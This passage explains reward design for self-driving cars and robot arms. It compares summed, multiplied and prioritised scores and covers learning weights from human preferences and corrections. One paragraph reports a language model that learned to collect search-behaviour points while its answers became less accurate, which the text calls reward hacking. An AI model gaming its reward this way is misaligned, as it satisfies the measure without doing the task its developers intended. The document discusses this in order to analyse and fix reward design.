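The fifth check compares each reward with a list of everything that matters about a drive. None of the ten rewards measures fuel, wear on the vehicle or pollution. They count people outside the car, if at all, only as objects the car might hit or come too close to. No term covers the delay the car causes them, or the fright it gives a cyclist by passing fast.

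The people with an interest in a drive include:

- passengers and other customers
- taxi and ride-sharing companies
- manufacturers
- regulators
- whoever funds the research
- pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars
- residents along the route
- the wider public

Knox and colleagues point out that the weight each group deserves can vary with the vehicle and the region. A designer may therefore need several rewards, or one that takes the setting into account.

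Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner found similar gaps in a later review, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They list nine papers whose rewards leave out comfort. They also found that designers consistently overlook economic aspects such as fuel, and that the simplest collision penalties are the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. None of the rewards they reviewed adapted to the driving context.

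Some of the missing attributes are hard to measure. For example, a car that brakes late but safely can make passengers briefly wonder whether it has detected the obstacle. Surveys might reveal this doubt, but they rely on biased self-reports, so Knox and colleagues suggest also looking at whether passengers use the service again.

Even progress is hard to measure. Suppose one car always stops halfway through its trips, and another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both cover half the distance on average, so a term for the share of the route completed scores them equally, though passengers would probably much prefer the car that cancels.

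The sixth check is for outcomes that the reward counts twice. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalises both collisions and repairs, where both penalties include damage to the car. Suppose the designer sets the collision penalty at 100, with 70 for harm to others and 30 for damage to the car. If the repair penalty subtracts another 30 for the same damage, damage to the car counts for 60, nearly as much as harm to others. The designer can fix this by removing car damage from the collision penalty.

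*Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) has a less obvious overlap, between its reward terms for speed and for distance covered along the lane. When a car drives straight along its lane, the distance it covers per step is its speed multiplied by the step's duration, so both terms measure the same thing. A car that goes twice as fast gets twice as much speed reward per step but finishes the route in half as many steps, so without discounting, the speed term gives no extra reward for finishing sooner.

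Adding every missing attribute would create new problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that too many terms make a reward harder to tune, send conflicting signals and obscure the main task. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so that the designer could add them without choosing weights. Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and in 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued each life saved at $11.6 million. Other outcomes, such as a passenger's fear, would still need a price.

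### Driving rewards from 2025 and 2026

Several of the faults are still common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, calls sparse or poorly shaped rewards a pervasive limitation. *Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards lane centring and steering. The 2026 reward that counts speed twice also penalises distance from the lane centre.

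Some designers are now more open about shaping. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) says it uses headway, the gap to the vehicle in front, as a shaping term and gives higher rewards for gaps that human drivers typically leave. Its reward also changes when the passenger asks for a fast or a comfortable ride, so passengers can influence the weights but pedestrians can't.

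The reward in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also fails the crash-or-park test. It gives 100 for reaching the goal and −50 for a collision. If parking scores 0 and the smaller rewards along the way are ignored, the indifference point is again a one-third chance of arriving, so driving with two crashes for every arrival scores the same on average as staying parked.

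In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) set out to fix a fault that Knox and colleagues had identified, in which a car crashes into an obstacle because waiting carries a larger penalty. Their reward penalises the car for getting dangerously close to other vehicles and obstacles, and no longer penalises it for running out of time. A collision subtracts between 25 and 50 from the reward, depending on speed, and a well-centred arrival adds 50.

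A stationary car loses 0.125 per step for not travelling at the desired speed. After 200 steps that adds up to 25, the same as the penalty for the mildest crash. Discounting helps, because with a factor of 0.99 the total penalty for waiting forever is only 12.5.

The reward also favours driving over parking even when the risk of a crash is high. A crash at the desired speed of 4 metres per second carries a penalty of about 42. If only the rewards at the end of a drive are counted, driving scores higher on average than parking when more than 45% of trips succeed and the rest end in such a crash.

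The new risk term reduced crashes. The simulated car crashed on 20% of junction crossings in the lightest traffic tested and 39% in the heaviest, compared with 43% and 62% under a reward based only on progress and traffic rules. But it left the road on 7 to 13% of crossings, which almost never happened when only the risk term was removed. The crash rates also depend on how well the algorithm learned, so they do not measure the reward alone.

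In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) use a reward of 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On those numbers alone, driving would score higher than parking even if 60% of drives ended by hitting a pedestrian. But the car must also keep a measure of risk, separate from the reward, below a limit. In "ethical" mode, this measure combines the average risk to everyone on the road, the inequality between their risks and the worst harm anyone could suffer.

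Li and Okhrin built a "selfish" mode for comparison, in which the measure covers only the risk to the car. They estimate harm from how much a collision changes each party's speed, which depends on their masses. When a 1,500-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian, about 95% of the change falls on the pedestrian and 5% on the car, so the selfish measure would count little of the harm. Someone who audited only the reward would find no difference between the two modes.

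In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) ranked the objectives instead of adding them together, with safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. A lower objective affects the choice only between actions that score nearly the same on the higher ones. In the heaviest traffic, the car crashed on 35% of crossings, compared with 54% for a similar system trained on a weighted sum.

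"Nearly equal" requires a tolerance, because under a strict ranking the car might stand still for a negligible gain in clearance. When the researchers lowered the tolerance from 0.4 to 0.2, crashes in the heaviest traffic fell from 51% to 35%. The designer no longer sets weights, but still has to decide how much loss of safety to ignore.

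## Adding or multiplying: how driving scores combine their parts

In the CARLA driving simulator, some cars learned to stop at green lights and wait for them to turn red. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) traces this habit to the reward, which came from an earlier driving system called Roach. The Roach reward adds up terms for having the right speed, position and direction, as set at each moment by hand-written rules. At a red light the right speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at every step. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that waited through the green could soon earn that reward again without risking a collision.

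Many cars dropped the habit later in training, but they still slowed down as they approached a green light. One car slowed from 4 metres per second to 3 before the light, then sped up to 5 after it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that slowing down improved the car's chances of catching the next red.

### Progress multiplied by penalties

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with a single source of reward, progress along the route, which penalties can only reduce. At each step the car earns

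(percentage of the route covered in this step) × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Each factor p is 1 while the car follows a rule and lower when it breaks it. A stationary car gets no reward, even if it breaks no rules, because it covers none of the route. The reward for the whole route is at most 100, so the car can't exploit a loophole to collect unlimited reward.

| Fault | Factor |
|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
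| Drifting from the centre of the lane | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Heading for a collision within one second | 0.5 |
| Harsh movement | Loses 1/12 for each of six comfort limits exceeded |

Serious infractions, including collisions, leaving the road and running a red light or stop sign, end the attempt, so the car earns nothing for the rest of the route. T is an extra deduction of 1 for a collision or running a red light, and 0 otherwise.

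Jaeger and colleagues say their reward specifies what to do, not how to do it. The lane-centre factor is an exception, since it rewards a way of driving. They kept it because the car ignored lanes without it.

The new reward also fails the crash-or-park test that Knox and colleagues applied to earlier driving rewards. Ignoring discounting, a car that crashes halfway scores 49 (50 earned minus a deduction of 1), while a parked car scores 0. A car that crashes after 95% of the route loses only the last 5 points and the deduction of 1. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small so that a car early in training still sets off. Multiplication stops the car from earning reward by standing still, but the car keeps what it earned before a crash.

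### What happened in training

CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with every infraction. Jaeger and colleagues trained cars on both rewards with two mini-batch sizes. The mini-batch size is the number of recorded driving steps the learning algorithm uses for each adjustment.

| Reward | Driving score, batches of 256 | Driving score, batches of 1,024 |
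|---|---|---|
| Roach (sum) | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL (product) | 21 | 38 |

With small batches the sum worked better, probably because it gives the car feedback at every moment on how it should be driving. With the sum and large batches, the car learned to stay still on many routes. A stationary car in the right place, pointing the right way, collects the position and direction rewards and loses only some of the speed reward. By the end of training the car had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest, but did not separately test, that large batches average out the random variation that would otherwise move the car away from this behaviour during training.

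Large batches matter because they let engineers run many simulators at once. With batches of 16,384 and 300 million driving steps, a planner trained with the CaRL reward reached a driving score of 64. Before scaling up, the designers had also changed the network and widened its view of the road. That version scored 31 with 10 million steps, so the effect of scale is fairly measured by the rise from 31 to 64. A planner built from hand-written rules still did better, scoring 73, though it had advance information about the hazards on each route.

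On a second benchmark, nuPlan, adding did better than multiplying. Jaeger and colleagues added the terms for near-collisions, speeding and comfort instead of multiplying by them, used the same weights as the benchmark's own score, and doubled the training data. The score rose from 91.3 to 93.9 in recorded traffic and from 90.6 to 93.1 in traffic that reacts to the car, though the extra data may explain part of the gain. In preliminary CARLA runs, the same added terms made the driving worse because a car could score on them without moving. A nuPlan car starts each test at the speed of the human driver in the recording, so it cannot avoid driving.

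Jaeger and colleagues designed their reward so that the best behaviour under it is also the best behaviour under the benchmark, so the reward can omit whatever the benchmark omits. CARLA's driving score ignores comfort. The reward has a comfort factor, but its limits are so wide that braking at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity, does not count as harsh. In nuPlan, where the limits come from human driving, the braking limit is about 4 metres per second squared. The researchers say they dropped their red-light penalty in nuPlan because its score does not count red lights and because the human drivers in the recordings often appear to cross on red, partly due to labelling errors.

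### A score with four factors and five terms

Another widely used score both multiplies and adds. The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, or EPDMS, rates a car's plan for the next four seconds. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses it to rate plans in simulated traffic, and *DriveWLA* (2026) writes it out in full. With the abbreviations spelled out, it is

collisions × drivable area × direction × traffic lights × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × history comfort + 2 × extended comfort) ÷ 16

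The first four factors are each 1 if the plan, respectively, causes no collision, stays on drivable ground, follows the direction of the lane and obeys the lights. Progress is the distance covered as a share of what a reference planner would cover. Time to collision checks for near misses. A plan fails lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of the lane for over two seconds. History comfort measures how smoothly the plan continues the car's motion so far, and extended comfort measures whether successive plans agree.

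A plan that makes 0.6 of the possible progress but is otherwise perfect scores (3 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2) ÷ 16 = 0.875. A plan that fails both comfort tests but is otherwise perfect scores 12 ÷ 16 = 0.75. A plan that causes a collision with another road user scores 0, whatever its progress and comfort, because the first factor is 0.

The evaluator also makes an exception for rules that the human driver broke. If the human in the recording scored zero on a test, every plan for that scene gets full marks on it. This avoids penalising a plan that crosses into the next lane to get round a parked lorry, as the human did. A plan that crosses recklessly also gets full marks on that test, though other tests may still penalise it.

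### Where the score and a person disagree

Inside the brackets, EPDMS is a weighted sum, so a gain on one part can offset a loss on another. Failing lane keeping lowers the score by 2 ÷ 16, as much as losing 0.4 of the possible progress. A plan that moves over to pass a stopped vehicle, failing lane keeping but making 0.9 of the possible progress, scores 13.5 ÷ 16, or 0.84. A plan that stays in the lane behind the vehicle and makes only 0.7 of the possible progress scores 14.5 ÷ 16, or 0.91.

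Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, collected 1,166 test cases that they suspected EPDMS might misjudge. Each case pairs the human driver's actual trajectory with an alternative. In 663 pairs, one trajectory keeps to its lane and the other makes more progress. In the remaining 503, the two differ only in progress, and the human is slower. One of the researchers marked the better trajectory in every pair.

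EPDMS's ranking matched the annotator's on 41.4% of the pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. In pairs that differ only in progress, EPDMS always scores the faster trajectory higher, but the annotator preferred the slower human one 60% of the time. A driver may have good reason to hold back, but the formula counts this only as lost progress. Because the researchers picked the cases for their difficulty, the 41.4% does not measure how often EPDMS is wrong in everyday driving. It also depends on one person's judgement, which nobody compared with anyone else's.

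Song and colleagues then trained a model that uses camera images and a map to choose between trajectories, and it agreed with the annotator on 76.0% of the pairs. However, always choosing the human driver's trajectory would have matched the annotator on 912 of the 1,166 pairs, or 78%. The model's input does not identify the human's trajectory, but for the lane-keeping cases its training labels simply favoured the human. The model may therefore have learned partly to recognise human driving instead of judging the situation.

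These disagreements matter more now that researchers use the score to train cars as well as test them. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, computed EPDMS for 16,384 candidate plans in every training scene and taught a network to prefer those with high scores, without showing it what the human driver did. They subtracted a further 0.2 from any plan that was inconsistent with the one before. That fault already lowers the score of an otherwise perfect plan by 0.125, so the total penalty is 0.325. Because the extra 0.2 is subtracted outside the product, a plan that causes a collision can lose it too.

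The planner in *VAULT* (Xing, Ke and colleagues, 2026) collects its own plans that receive a perfect score and learns to imitate them. On an older version of the score with fewer terms, it averaged 92.9 for progress, while human drivers averaged 87.5. For comfort, it averaged 99.0 and the humans 99.9. The humans still had a slightly higher total, 94.8 to 94.6. It is doubtful that the extra progress is an improvement, since the annotator in *DriveCritic* often preferred the slower of two plans.

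### A choice that no weighted sum can make

Suppose a car has three ways to cross a town, each scored from 0 to 1 for speed and for smoothness. The first is as fast as possible but very rough, the second is perfectly smooth but extremely slow, and the third is middling on both.

| Option | Speed | Smoothness | Sum, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
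| Fast | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Smooth | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Balanced | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Many passengers would choose the balanced option, but a weighted sum never selects it unless the designer makes speed and smoothness count against the car. With positive weights w₁ and w₂, the balanced option scores 0.45(w₁ + w₂), which is at most 0.9 times the larger weight, while one of the extreme options scores the full larger weight. On a graph, the balanced option lies just below the straight line between the other two, and a weighted sum with positive weights never picks a point below that line. A designer who keeps adjusting the weights will see the car jump from one extreme to the other. Multiplying the speed and smoothness scores selects the balanced option without any adjustment.

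Adding the scores can be defended. A car that took the fast option on half its trips and the smooth one on the other half would average 0.5 on both measures, which is better than 0.45. Alternating might be better for a delivery company that cares only about averages over a year, but a passenger would find every trip either rough or very slow. Multiplying the scores for each trip and then averaging the results reflects the passenger's experience, because every trip scores 0.

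### When adding is right

Utility theory, the mathematics of consistent preferences, has a condition for when a sum is the right form. It is called additive independence, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa explain it in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Imagine a choice between two coin tosses:

- heads gives a fast, safe trip and tails a slow, unsafe one
- heads gives a fast, unsafe trip and tails a slow, safe one

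Suppose one coin toss gives a trip that is either fast and safe or slow and dangerous, and another gives a trip that is either fast and dangerous or slow and safe. Both offer a 50% chance of a fast trip and a 50% chance of a safe one, and they differ only in how speed and safety are paired. A sum can represent a person's preferences if and only if the person is indifferent between the two gambles in every such pair, although each part may need to be rescaled along its own curve before it is added.

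Fuel and road tolls roughly satisfy the condition, at least for small amounts, because only the total bill matters. Speed and safety don't, because someone who gets nothing out of a fast trip that ends in a crash would choose the first toss, which offers a chance of a trip that is both fast and safe. Adding the parts gives both tosses the same average score. If good is 1 and bad is 0, multiplying them gives the first toss an average of 0.5 and the second 0.

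Between the sum and the product lies a whole family of scores. If a person's attitude to gambles on speed does not depend on how safe the trip is, and the reverse also holds, then with each part measured from 0 to 1 the score has the form

k₁ × speed + k₂ × safety + (1 − k₁ − k₂) × speed × safety

When k₁ and k₂ add up to 1, this is a sum, and when both are 0 it is a product. A designer can set the constants by asking people to rate two trips on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The rating for a fast but unsafe trip is k₁, and the rating for a safe trip that gets nowhere is k₂. If people answer 0 and 0.3, the score becomes 0.3 × safety + 0.7 × speed × safety. A parked car then scores 0.3 and a crash scores 0, so this simple formula passes the crash-or-park test.

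The same problem can arise outside driving. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a language model to answer questions by searching for evidence. The reward added points for a correct answer and for basing the answer on the retrieved text, and deducted points for excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed requests. After about 1,000 training steps the reward stood near 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on separate test questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The model was earning points for how it searched without getting the answers right. Verma then multiplied the other terms by a factor that is 0 for a wrong answer and about 0.73 for a perfect one, and reports that the reward hacking stopped. A version without this factor did worse, though some of Verma's later test results for the finished model conflict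 with one another. The factor also removes the deductions when the answer is wrong, so a wrong answer after twenty pointless searches scores the same as a wrong answer after one. If the model gets nearly everything wrong, it learns almost nothing from the other terms.

### What each alternative costs

Multiplying also has a drawback, because once one factor is 0, the others no longer affect the score. EPDMS gives 0 both to a plan that runs a red light on an empty road and to one that hits a pedestrian, so if every available plan breaks such a rule, the score cannot identify the least bad. Zeros also stall learning. Jaeger and colleagues warn that the factor for a fault that a car cannot avoid while it is still learning, such as jerky driving, must stay above 0, or the car will never receive any reward.

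A designer who multiplies also needs a meaningful zero for each feature, because shifting a scale can change which plan wins. Suppose one plan scores 0.2 and 0.9 on two features and another scores 0.5 on both. Their products are 0.18 and 0.25, so the second wins. If the designer adds 1 to both plans' scores on the first feature, the products become 1.08 and 0.75, and the first wins. Adding a constant to a feature would not change the ranking under a sum. Changing a feature's units can reorder a sum but not a product, so a designer who multiplies does not have to convert between metres and jerk.

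With constraints, the designer maximises one feature and sets limits on the rest. If the car in the town must score at least 0.4 on both measures, only the balanced option qualifies. But constraints in reinforcement learning usually apply to averages, so a car that alternates between the extremes also qualifies. The car gets no credit for doing better than a limit requires, and sometimes no available behaviour satisfies all the limits. Many algorithms enforce a limit with a penalty whose weight rises while the car breaks the limit and falls while the car meets it, so at any given moment the car is learning from a weighted sum.

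Strict priorities remove the need for exchange rates between features. In 2019 Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed rulebooks for self-driving cars, in which each rule measures how badly a trajectory violates it and an ordering determines which rules take precedence. If harm to pedestrians ranks above comfort, no amount of comfort can make up for extra harm. Designers add tolerances, as Abouelazm and colleagues did, so that a tiny difference in safety doesn't decide the outcome.

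Tolerances can make the ranking inconsistent. Suppose safety comes first, but differences of up to 0.2 do not count. Plan A scores 1.0 for safety and 0 for progress, plan B 0.85 and 0.5, and plan C 0.7 and 1.0. B beats A, because their safety is close enough and B makes more progress. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because their safety differs by 0.3. The designer can avoid this cycle by first discarding every plan whose safety score is more than 0.2 below the highest, then choosing the remaining plan with the most progress, which is B. Without A, the same procedure would choose C, so a plan can change the decision even when it is not chosen itself.

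In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, by Yu, Wu and Ke, the designer writes pass-fail tests for a whole trajectory, such as reaching a certain speed, along with measurements that help the agent learn. The program compares trajectories first by how many tests they pass, then by how hard those tests are, and last by the measurements. A network learns a return that fits these comparisons, and a second network divides it among the individual steps. On standard simulated control tasks, the agents did as well as or better than agents with hand-written rewards. Counting tests is risky when some matter far more than others, because a trajectory that fails only a collision test ranks above one that fails two comfort tests.

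The designer can also keep the objectives separate and leave the trade-off for later. Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026), in *Driving on Registers*, trained a planner to predict each part of its driving score separately, so that a user can give more weight to comfort or progress without retraining it, though someone still has to choose the weights. Other methods look for every policy that no other policy beats on all objectives, and let a person choose among them. With two objectives this may give a short list, but with nine the list can include almost every policy, since a policy only has to do better than each other policy on at least one objective, which can differ from one comparison to the next.

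Scoring the parts separately during training can reintroduce trade-offs that nobody chose. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *HAD* that a single combined score is too coarse and can lead to reward hacking. Their method compares each plan with a group of similar ones, one measure at a time. It subtracts the group's average, divides by the standard deviation (a measure of spread), and then adds the results with weights. If half the plans in a group collide, they receive −1 on the collision measure and the rest receive +1. If half the plans score 0.80 for progress and half score 0.82, those scores also become −1 and +1. Before the weights apply, avoiding a collision then counts no more than a 0.02 gain in progress.

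Changing how a score combines its features cannot make up for a missing feature. Path C passes too close to the person in the living room, but it was at least as good as the other two paths on both measured features. It therefore wins whether the score multiplies the features, ranks them by strict priority, or sets any limits that the other two paths could meet. It would also be the only path on a list of unbeaten options.

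## A robot arm near a person: learned weights and unlisted features

If the reward included a feature for distance from people, a planner could rank path C below the others, but the designer would still have to choose the feature's weight. The person in the chair probably couldn't name the right number either. But most people can say which of two movements they prefer, or push a robot's arm to where they want it, and software can work out weights from those preferences or corrections.

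### Weights from comparisons

Suppose a wheeled robot with an arm is bringing someone a cup of coffee. It can take a 10-metre path that comes within 0.4 metres of the person, or a 12-metre path that stays 1.0 metre away. If a path's score is v times its clearance, minus its length, the two paths score 0.4v − 10 and 1.0v − 12. If the person prefers the longer path, then 0.6v > 2, so a metre of clearance is worth more than 3.3 metres of length to them. If they would also choose the 10-metre path over a 13-metre one with 1.0 metre of clearance, then 0.6v < 3, so v is between 3.3 and 5.

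The same reasoning works with more features. If a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, then

w₁(f₁(A) − f₁(B)) + … + wₙ(fₙ(A) − fₙ(B)) > 0

This inequality divides the space of possible weights with a flat plane and rules out everything on one side. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes software that chooses each question so that the answer will remove as much of the remaining volume as possible. If every question split the volume in half, ten answers would leave about a thousandth of it. In a driving simulator, this method found the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not build new trajectories for them.

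People sometimes give the wrong answer, so these methods lower the probability of the weights on the losing side instead of discarding them. Katz, Maleki and colleagues, in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, use the same formula for this as Sadigh and colleagues:

probability of choosing A = 1/(1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

where R is the return. If a set of weights scores A 2 points above B, it predicts that the person will choose A 88% of the time. If the person chooses B, those weights lose ground but stay in play.

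This change creates a problem for the volume criterion. If A and B are identical, every set of weights makes both answers equally likely, so either answer halves the probability of every set. The criterion counts this as removing half the volume, although the answer carries no information. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, reports that later researchers judged the criterion ill-posed because it fails in some cases. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), choosing the questions expected to yield the most information reduced the number of answers needed, and participants significantly preferred the resulting behaviour.

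Informative questions can still be strange. Katz and colleagues give an example in which a person is asked whether a car should repeatedly crash into another vehicle or leave the road and drive backwards. They preferred to show people two trajectories, each the best under some plausible set of weights.

### Weights from a hand on the arm

Sadigh and colleagues turned to comparisons partly because people find it hard to demonstrate a movement with a many-jointed arm. Correcting an arm that is already moving can be easier. In a common method, the robot compares the path it had planned with the path the person guided it along, and changes each weight by

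α × (feature total on the person's path − feature total on the robot's path)

where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.5, a person who moves the arm from a clearance of 0.4 metres to 0.7 raises the weight on clearance by 0.15. The robot plans again with the new weights, and the person can correct it again.

In *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning*, Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues (2023) tested this on a real Franka arm that had to move tomatoes past an obstacle. The arm's reward for human preferences had four features: height above the table, distance from the obstacle, which side of the obstacle the arm passed, and speed. The researchers set the weights on path length and collisions by hand.

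The researchers learned and planned the path separately from the speed, because combining the two created loopholes. When the reward favoured moving fast, the arm took a longer path. When it favoured being in a certain region, the arm slowed down there to collect more reward.

Fourteen people chose their own preferences and demonstrated them in one layout. Most were satisfied with the first path the robot planned in each of two new layouts. On average, they spent 16.5 seconds guiding the arm before they were satisfied. The robot failed to capture one participant's strict preference about height, even though height was a listed feature, and that participant had to give three rounds of feedback.

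In a second experiment, the researchers told participants to teach three preferences: pass on the near side of the obstacle, keep far from it and stay high. The learned paths differed from the participants' demonstrations by 14 to 20% of the distance from start to goal, depending on the layout. Two other paths, each designed to violate one preference, differed by 23 to 39%. Participants also rated the learned paths higher. This is good evidence that people can teach a few listed preferences quickly, but the study did not compare the method with another way of learning them.

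### When the reason is not on the list

A push changes many things at once. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, describe a person dragging an arm away from a laptop. The drag also moves the arm away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture. If the reward has features for some of these side effects but not for the laptop, the update rule attributes the correction to those features.

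*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) shows this happening with a coffee cup. The robot had a feature for its hand's distance from the table but none for the angle of the cup. When a person turned the robot's wrist to keep the cup upright, the hand's height also changed slightly, so the robot changed the weight it gave to height. The arm swung erratically up and down as the weight changed.

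Suppose each turn of the wrist lifts the hand by 4 centimetres. The robot will infer that the person wants the cup higher, and the person will then have to push it back down. More corrections of the same kind will make the weight on height less accurate, and the cup will stay tilted.

An earlier remedy was to update only the weight of the feature that a push changes most. This helps when the person's reason for pushing is on the list of features and the push changes other features by accident, but not when the reason is missing from the list.

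### Noticing that no weighting fits

Bobu and colleagues' method has the robot estimate how well its features explain what the person did. They assume that the probability of a demonstrated trajectory is proportional to

exp(−β × cost)

where the cost is the weighted sum of the listed features. If β is large, the person nearly always picks low-cost trajectories. If β is zero, the choice is random. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights. If some set of weights makes the demonstration look nearly optimal, β comes out high for that set. If the person seems to be acting at random under every set, β is low throughout, which suggests that a feature is missing. The weights must have a fixed overall size for this to work, because doubling them has the same effect as doubling β.

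For a single push, the calculation has to be fast enough to run while the arm is moving. The estimate becomes

β = k/(2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the push, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is a constant. Someone who wants the hand lower will push roughly straight down, so u is close to u\* and β is high. Someone who turns the wrist and happens to lift the hand uses far more effort than lifting it required, so β is low. The robot then makes a smaller update when the listed features are less likely to explain the push.

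Twelve people tried this on a real arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked a feature for what they were correcting, its behaviour was significantly closer to the target than with a fixed β (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the difference was not significant. Participants also reported less unintended learning, but they did not rate the robot significantly better at doing the task the way they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a correction still holds the cup at the wrong angle.

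The method can also produce high confidence in a wrong explanation. In another experiment, 12 people guided the arm while keeping the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from a person. From one starting position, β was low for every set of weights, as it should have been. From another, some of the paths also kept well clear of a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that people were avoiding the laptop. A robot that learned this would seem to work only while the laptop stayed in the same place.

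Demonstrations can also look noisy when the relevant feature is on the list. People asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, whereas the cost formula favoured dropping to the table at once. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β does not show whether a feature is missing or the model of human behaviour is wrong. They also warn that omissions are harder to detect with richer sets of features, because some combination can usually explain any one correction. More varied corrections make such accidental explanations less likely.

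### Teaching the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for help when β is low. The person guides the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong, such as directly above a laptop, to a place where it no longer matters. This path is called a feature trace. A neural network learns to give each position a value between 0 and 1 that falls along the trace. Each position should have a higher value than every later one, so a trace of 39 positions, the average in the experiments, provides 741 comparisons. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the original push to set the weight.

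On a real arm with one feature missing, this method gave a more accurate reward than learning from the same number of full demonstrations, at every number tested up to ten. Twelve volunteers then taught features in a simulator. Their features were far better than random ones and not significantly worse than the researchers' own, although a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

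The researchers told the volunteers which feature to teach, and nearly all the volunteers were men with a technical background. A feature like comfort may also be too abstract to teach by moving a robot arm. The network's inputs are the positions of the robot's joints and of known objects, so it cannot learn to avoid something whose position the robot does not record.

Feature traces may not be the best way to handle missing features. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) reports that a learner combining all three kinds of feedback did better than one using feature traces when features were missing. That comparison used a real arm but a simulated teacher.

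Katz and colleagues started with four hand-written driving features and, without asking for traces, trained a neural network on people's comparisons to supply a fifth. The extra feature improved predictions of later choices for 14 of 15 people, by 2 to 21%. The exception was the person whose choices the original features already predicted best. Here too, the learned feature was limited by its inputs, which were only the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and its distance from one other car.

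Ngui and colleagues let the person rearrange the scene while the robot repeats the same movement, to find out which object matters. If moving the laptop makes the movement acceptable, the robot's speed and posture cannot be the reason, because they have not changed. The researchers tested this with a laptop the robot had to avoid and an irrelevant cup beside it. None of their models could tell the two objects apart using corrections to the robot's path. When the feedback came from moving the laptop, one model learned roughly the right region, while two others marked too wide an area as bad. The researchers generated all the feedback themselves, so it is unclear whether other people would find this way of giving feedback natural.

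A listed feature can also get the wrong weight because the demonstrations hardly covered it. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may move it past a laptop at widely varying distances, which looks like indifference to the laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a method that looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations and has the robot name them when it asks for more demonstrations. In a test with 12 people and a real arm, demonstrations that followed such a request raised the quality of the learned behaviour by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unguided demonstrations lowered it by 0.018, and demonstrations given after people saw the robot's current behaviour lowered it by 0.016.

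These differences are statistically significant but small. They depend partly on the learning step, which gave the named feature extra weight. The robot always named the right feature in this test because the researchers had chosen it in advance.

### From goals to weights

All these methods start with a list of features and repair it when something goes wrong. In August 2026, Shi and Knox proposed a procedure for drawing up the initial list. Its last step is to fit the weights to a person's comparisons.

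| Step | Result | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| List the goals and ask why each matters | Fundamental objectives | The designer's judgement |
| Find something measurable for each objective | Candidate outcomes | The designer's judgement |
| Pick the cheapest set that covers the outcomes | Features | A proof, if the designer's map of causes is right |
| Ask for comparisons | Weights | Known results on the number of questions, if the answers are right and a weighted sum fits |

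The first two steps are questioning the goals and searching for proxies, as described at the start. If nothing measurable represents an objective, Shi and Knox advise breaking it into smaller ones. If an agent could easily exploit one measure, they advise using several, chosen so that an agent could satisfy them all only by doing roughly what the designer wants.

For the third step, the designer draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects and assigns each outcome a measurement cost. An outcome is covered if the designer measures it or if all its direct causes are covered. Suppose fast starts and sudden stops cause jerk, and jerk makes a person uneasy. Measuring unease requires a survey and costs 10, measuring jerk costs 3, and measuring starts and stops costs 2 each. Measuring jerk covers unease at the lowest cost, 3, compared with 4 for measuring both starts and stops and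 10 for the survey.

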